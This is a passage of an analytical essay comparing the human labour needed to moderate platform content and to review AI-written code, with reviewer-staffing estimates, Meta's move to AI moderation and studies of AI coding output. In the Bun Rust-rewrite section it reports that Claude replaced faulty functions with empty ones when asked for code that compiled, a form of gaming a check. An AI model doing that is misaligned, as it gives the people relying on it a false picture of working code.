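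The Commission's examples of what platforms must report do not include handling time, meaning how long a reviewer spends on each item, so the table uses three assumptions. Thirty seconds might be enough for obvious spam. Two minutes would let a reviewer watch a short video and check it against a rule. Ten minutes would cover a disputed case in which the reviewer also reads the user's explanation and looks at earlier posts. The staff figures come from the formula used for the bank's payments.

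| Work done by people | Items a day | Staff at 30 seconds | Staff at 2 minutes | Staff at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening every upload | 464 million | 900,000 | 3.6 million | 18 million |
| Deciding every removal | 2.1 million | 4,000 | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Deciding every appeal | 138,000 | 270 | 1,100 | 5,400 |

If TikTok had 10,000 reviewers, the number YouTube once gave for its own workforce, the volume gap for screening would be 90 at thirty seconds per video and 1,800 at ten minutes. Thirty seconds is already optimistic, since many videos last longer, so no plausible handling time would bring the gap near 1.

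Appeals fit within the same workforce at all three handling times and would exceed it only on harsher assumptions. If only 25% of appeals succeeded, as at YouTube in early 2020, there would be about 25 million appeals in the quarter, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 10,800 people.

For removals, the gap depends on how long a reviewer spends on each video. With 10,000 reviewers, it is 0.4 at thirty seconds, 1.6 at two minutes and 8 at ten minutes. These figures are too low, because reviewers also have to check innocent videos that the software flagged. If they cleared one video for every one they removed, the gap at two minutes would be about 3. TikTok could make this range much narrower by publishing how long its reviewers take.

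A platform could also have plenty of reviewers overall but none who read the language in which a crisis has just begun. A reviewer who reads only Portuguese cannot judge a joke in Hungarian. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier coverage reached about 80 languages. If nobody at Meta ever reviewed posts in a particular language, the company has no earlier human review to return to in that language.

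Livestreams are the one part of moderation where speed matters as much as volume. A reviewer can look at a recorded video at any hour, but a livestream may end before anyone reaches it. TikTok acted on about 47 million livestreams in the quarter, or 518,000 a day, with measures that included warnings and withdrawing payments. Reviewing them at two minutes each would occupy about 4,000 people. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to notice and judge a stream that lasted five, the speed gap would be 2, and adding reviewers would help only if they noticed it sooner.

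### Meta's change of 2026

Meta has gone furthest in announcing that machines will take over decisions people used to make. It was already moving this way in May 2025, when it wrote that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were performing better than people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025). It also used them to set aside posts that almost certainly broke no rules, so that reviewers could focus on the rest.

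In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those companies. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta employed thousands of contractors to review posts and did not say how many it would cut.

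Meta bases its case on early tests. It says that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and that another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Some of these results are plausible because software can combine signals that reviewers see separately. For example, someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looks harmless to a person, but together they suggest that the account was stolen.

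In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it will let AI lead enforcement only where the AI has consistently done better than existing systems in every test. It also compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People will still write the policies, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and handle reports to the police.

By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same two figures. The Financial Times also reported that Meta expected to save billions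 of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality, saying that in tests since March its models had made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations.

Some employees gave reporters a different account. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight. In November others told the Guardian that moderation was a "mess", that the AI handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

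Reports differ on how deeply Meta cut its teams. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some "skeleton teams" had two-thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) relays the same Guardian interviews but says layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds. The affected teams therefore lost between a third and two-thirds of their staff. Neither article gives the number of teams affected. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reports that Meta also cut 8,000 jobs across the company in May, but that total is not a count of reviewers.

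Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Meta wants to justify a cheaper system, and employees may be defending their colleagues' jobs. But both accounts can be true, because 13 percent is an average. Suppose people are equally accurate in all languages, and the AI makes 20 percent fewer errors than they do in the languages used for nine posts in ten, but 50 percent more in the others. The AI would then make 13 percent fewer errors overall. Users who write in the other languages would still be much worse off, and the staff who handle their complaints would see mostly failures.

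One outside measure points towards the employees' view. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. But the group counts only the cases it learns about, and it may have learned about more as it became better known. Its figures also do not include the number of accounts Meta took down correctly.

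Meta could settle much of this by publishing its test results by language and by type of rule. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for this within days of the March announcement. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the possibility that AI could enforce the rules at a scale that "human review alone cannot reach" and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and called for regular audits of how the systems perform in use. Meta does not seem to have published the detailed results.

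### Fewer reviewers, more videos

Available evidence suggests that the number of reviewers is falling while the amount of work grows, though the public figures on the work are better than those on reviewers. TikTok's monthly users in the EU rose from 135.9 million in October 2023 to 178 million in the second half of 2025. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, reported in August that the audience was still growing and that the company's moderation staff had shrunk significantly since 2024.

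The human share of content moderation can fall quickly, as it appears to have done at TikTok. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million removals worldwide for the last quarter of 2025, of which automated systems made 152.6 million and people made about 22.7 million. In the second quarter of 2026, automated systems made 183.3 million of 188.3 million removals, and people made about 5 million. Unless TikTok changed what it counts as automated, the number of removals made by people fell by 78 percent in six months.

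There is no evidence that TikTok's decisions got worse over those months. The number of videos it reinstated fell from 8.4 million to 6.3 million, even though it removed more. Fewer mistakes could explain the drop, but so could fewer appeals or stricter review of them.

If TikTok employed just enough people for the removals they made, taking over all removals at the end of 2025 would have required about 8 times its workforce at that time. By mid-2026 it would have required 38 times the workforce it had then, although total removals had grown by only 7 percent. The volume gap in telephone switching came mostly from growth in calls, but here it would come almost entirely from a smaller workforce.

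This kind of gap is easier to close, at least at first. A platform that dismissed its reviewers last year could hire many of them back, and might train new ones in two or three months, about as long as call centres need. Rebuilding the workforce becomes harder once the outside companies close their offices or move their staff to other work. Many reviewers may also be reluctant to return. Harrison Dupré mentions complaints about low pay and poor treatment at Sama, Meta's longtime contractor in Africa, whose staff had to view some of the most disturbing material online.

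The software also needs some human reviewers. YouTube says that human decisions train its software and help correct it, and The Decoder reports that Meta's models learned from past decisions by people. If people reviewed only a tenth as many posts, the platform would have fewer new examples to train its software on new slang or a new kind of fraud. It would also have fewer experienced reviewers to compare the software with, and Meta's test for handing over decisions depends on that comparison.

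### Checking a sample

A platform that cannot review every post can still check how well its software works by having people review a random sample. If TikTok picked 10,000 published videos at random each day, about 80 people could review them at two minutes each. If four in every thousand broke the rules, reviewers would find about 40 a day and 3,600 in a quarter, enough to estimate the true share of rule-breaking videos to within about 3 percent of its value. Unlike TikTok's accuracy figure, this estimate would include violations that nobody had flagged.

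Checking for wrongful removals takes even less work. Sixteen people could review 2,000 removed videos a day. If 97.6 percent of removals were correct, they would find about 48 mistakes, and their daily estimate of accuracy would usually be within 0.7 percentage points of the true figure.

TikTok would learn little about small languages from a sample of this size. If the 2,000 videos were spread evenly over 50 languages, each language would get 40, and at the same accuracy TikTok would find about one mistake per language each day. It would have to draw a separate sample for each language or combine the results over several weeks.

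Sampling also does nothing about the posts outside the sample. If one video in ten million showed a terrible crime, TikTok's users would upload about 46 of them a day, but a daily sample of 10,000 videos would include one about every three years. Sampling therefore works well for managing the software but rarely catches rare, severe cases. It would be even worse for checking code written by AI, where one fault in unread code can stop a whole service.

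### Limiting uploads

People could screen every video if far fewer were posted. At two minutes per video, 10,000 reviewers could watch about 1.3 million a day, or one in every 360 that TikTok users now publish. If TikTok has a billion users, going roughly by Social Media Today's figures, limiting uploads to what those reviewers could watch would allow each user one video every two years. Few people would accept that, and most would probably move to a platform without the limit.

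Bad posts, unlike the bank's small payments, would keep coming if people had to check them by hand, because other people's software produces much of the material that platforms block. TikTok prevented the creation of more than 352 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and removed more than 6.2 billion fake likes. Limiting each account to a few uploads a day would slow spammers down only if the platform could also stop them from opening more accounts, which also requires software.

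It seems more practical to limit how far a post can spread before somebody reviews it. Two-thirds of the videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020 had ten views or fewer. A platform could show each new video to a small audience and have a person watch it before recommending it to millions. With 10,000 reviewers, TikTok could check roughly the most popular 0.28 percent of its uploads. The rule would delay videos of breaking news and miss posts that do harm without a large audience, such as a threat to a classmate.

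A platform could also have people enforce fewer rules, which resembles the option YouTube rejected in 2020. Of the 11.4 million videos it removed that quarter, 3.8 million broke its child safety rules, 3.2 million were spam and 1.7 million contained nudity. At two minutes per video, about 325 reviewers could have decided all the child safety cases, and YouTube had thousands. But without software to find those videos, the reviewers would have had to wait for viewers to report them.

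## Reviewing code written by AI

In most software teams, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it and comments on it or approves it before somebody merges it into the main program. AI now writes many of these changes, and far more arrive than before. Programmers have started to approve some without comment and to leave others to AI reviewers, much as Meta has begun to do with posts.

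People may have to take over either writing the code or reading it. They would have to write it by hand only if the AI tools failed or a company stopped using them, but they may want to read it every day while the tools are working normally. The gap between the amount of code and what people could handle is different for each job.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

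The announcement itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with use, roughly doubling after nine months. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase came from company-wide trends.

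They describe these results as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company was an unusually good place to try AI. It did not limit spending on the tools and had many new code repositories (separate collections of code). Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The review gap is probably growing more slowly at other companies, although better AI tools may change that.

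By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI, but He and colleagues could not see how staff applied the label. Public data cannot provide an independent estimate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public files on the code-sharing site GitHub that have a name reserved for instructions to coding agents. It warns that developers choose whether to credit an AI, so such counts reveal little about how much finished software AI has written.

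The company could still write its software by hand. If developers returned to their pace of early 2025, they would produce about 48 percent as many pull requests as they do now, a volume gap of 2.1. If they lost only the part of the gain that He and colleagues attribute to AI, the gap would be about 1.5. The company would ship new features at about the same pace as a year earlier, which its customers accepted at the time.

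### Who read the extra code

The number of developers grew too, so the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
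| Review by AI | 19 percent | 84 percent |

People did more reviewing than before, commenting on about two thirds more pull requests. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and their share of the total rose from 11 to 32 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

To get a written human comment on every pull request, the company would need nearly five times as much of this reviewing as it gets now, compared with 2.6 times before. Both figures overstate the gap because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, so the near doubling is more informative than either figure.

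Pull requests that still received a commented review also waited longer. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging or closing, and that minimum rose to a peak of 114 hours before settling at about 73. The company's overall delays fell in 2026 because more changes bypassed these reviewers, including some that software approved automatically.

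The number of human comments on AI-written code may overstate how much people check it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of public projects, found that AI-written pull requests often get no review, and that when they do, other AI agents do most of the reviewing. A substantial share of the human comments were instructions to the agent about what to do next, not assessments of the code.

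### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users install.

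Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases at each step to the later stages, where people review changes and launch products.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels, and extra wheels produce no extra cars. For a stage that depends equally on code and human effort, each starting at 1, the standard formula is:

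output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from this pattern without timing any reviews. Other explanations could account for part of it. AI may write longer code for the same feature, and a team that releases once a month can put more into each release without publishing more often. Customer demand may also be a limit. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

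Their results fit with those of He and colleagues if companies respond differently to the same shortage of reviewers. A company that insists on human review releases software more slowly, while one that lets changes bypass reviewers produces more output and more unread code.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes having AI translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Zig relies on programmers to release memory at the right moment, and mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

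Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once for 11 days. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner spent about three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude, then monitored the work and changed the instructions when something went wrong. For instance, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some faulty functions with empty ones.

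Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so his account is also self-reported. Willison (2026) confirmed one part of it by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. This shows that the new version is in use but not how well it works.

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs and found that reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer caught more than half of the defects. At that pace, reading the change once would take about 5,050 hours. Finishing in the same 11 days would take 107 reviewers working six productive hours a day, with normal weekends off.

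Faster reading needs fewer people but probably finds less. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) uses records from 35 industrial projects. At an avionics firm, colleagues who inspected code at 214 lines an hour found 68 percent of the defects. Developers who checked their own code at 709 lines an hour found 14 percent, even with an automatic checking tool. Part of the difference may come from who did the reading. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends a pace below 500 lines an hour.

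| Lines an hour | Share of defects found | Hours to read the Bun change | Reviewers to finish in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (Kemerer and Paulk) | More than half | 5,050 | 107 |
| 214 (Nichols, inspection by colleagues) | 68 percent | 4,720 | 100 |
| 500 (AgileConnection, upper limit) | Not stated | 2,020 | 43 |
| 709 (Nichols, developers' own review) | 14 percent | 1,420 | 30 |

Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or about 4,700 hours. Reading Claude's version at 200 lines an hour would take slightly longer. Reading is usually quicker than writing, but a mechanical translation is fairly quick to write, and the new code was longer than the old. Reading only the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust that Sumner counted in July would still take 3,900 hours. Careful reading would therefore have used up most of the time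 the AI saved.

Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself. If he had read for 12 hours a day, he would have covered about 26,000 lines, or 2.6 percent of the change.

Reviewers did not have to finish in 11 days, because code can be read later. Claude Code began using the new version on 17 June, 34 days after Sumner merged it. Reading the code in those 34 days would have taken 35 people. But if the three engineers in Sumner's estimate were the only people who knew Bun well enough to review the code, the volume gap would still have been about 12.

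### Whether tests can replace reading

Sumner relied more on tests than on reading the code. Bun already had a large set of automated tests, and their language did not depend on whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. On one Linux system, the tests made about 1.39 million separate checks. He merged the change only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.

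Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a command that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the instruction inside the command, but Rust leaves both out of the version that users install. The program therefore worked for its developers and failed for some users.

In another case, Claude set a storage limit to a temporary value, which reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects have. Claude had labeled the value as a stand-in in a comment beside it, so a careful human reader would probably have noticed it, but the AI reviewers apparently let it through.

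Nineteen known faults in a million lines is a good result, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Reviewers working at the recommended pace could have missed up to half of the defects. For this job, the tests were probably more worthwhile than 5,000 hours of reading.

The tests worked so well because the old version of Bun defined the right behaviour. A new feature has no earlier version to match, so somebody has to decide what it should do and write tests for that. If the same AI writes both the feature and its tests, a misunderstanding of the request can end up in both, and every test will pass.

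Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought of. After the merge, the Bun team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding generated inputs into the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion runs, this testing had produced about 15 proposed fixes. People review these fixes, and 15 is a manageable number.

### Hiring reviewers, automating review or losing the ability to check

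A company could treat review as an ordinary staffing problem. The average developer in He and colleagues' study changed about 12,500 lines in April 2026, up from 5,200 before the mandate. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take 62 hours, or nearly half of a developer's productive month, compared with a fifth before. The company has enough people to read everything, but they would have much less time to produce new code, and much of the gain from AI would be lost.

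Cost also discourages this approach. The company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, which is a guess, reading that developer's code would cost more than $6,000.

Automation is cheaper, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents have made human inspection unnecessary. It cites research at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews mostly miss deep logic errors and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. This seems to conflict with the 68 percent that Nichols reports, probably because the two describe different practices. A formal inspection at 200 lines an hour is much slower than the quick approval common in software companies today. An AI reviewer may well replace the quick approval without finding fewer bugs.

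However, if the main value of review is that a second person learns how the code works, handing review to a machine removes that value. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements, while people also commented on understanding, testing and sharing knowledge. After a few years of automated review, a company might employ many capable programmers who have never read most of its software. They could still check a change, but each review would take longer because they would first have to learn the surrounding code.

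Bun largely avoided this problem. Sumner says the new code follows the old so closely that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. Code that AI writes from scratch has no earlier version that people already understand.

Staffing therefore looks possible but expensive, and the loss of understanding looks plausible, though none of these studies measured it directly. A company can reduce both problems by choosing what people must read. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and monitoring which code nobody reads any more. Carefully reading only the riskiest fifth of the changes, such as those that handle payments or passwords, would take each developer about 12 hours a month.

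### Evidence on defects and outages

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. After the researchers allowed for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

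At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, and the researchers had no records that could separate the two.

Studies of public projects give more reason for concern. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) summarises research finding that agents' code contains more redundancy than people's, and that developers keep less of it and change it more often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion to review AI-written code. It also found that code grew more in length and complexity when developers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestions than when they adopted a person's. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which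 later developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain.

Evidence on outages is much weaker. He and colleagues say their measures miss incidents, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Faults can also stay hidden for years. NATS's flight plan software ran for almost five years before one unusual plan stopped it. At He and colleagues' company, the share of code written by AI rose most steeply from late 2025, but their data end in April 2026.
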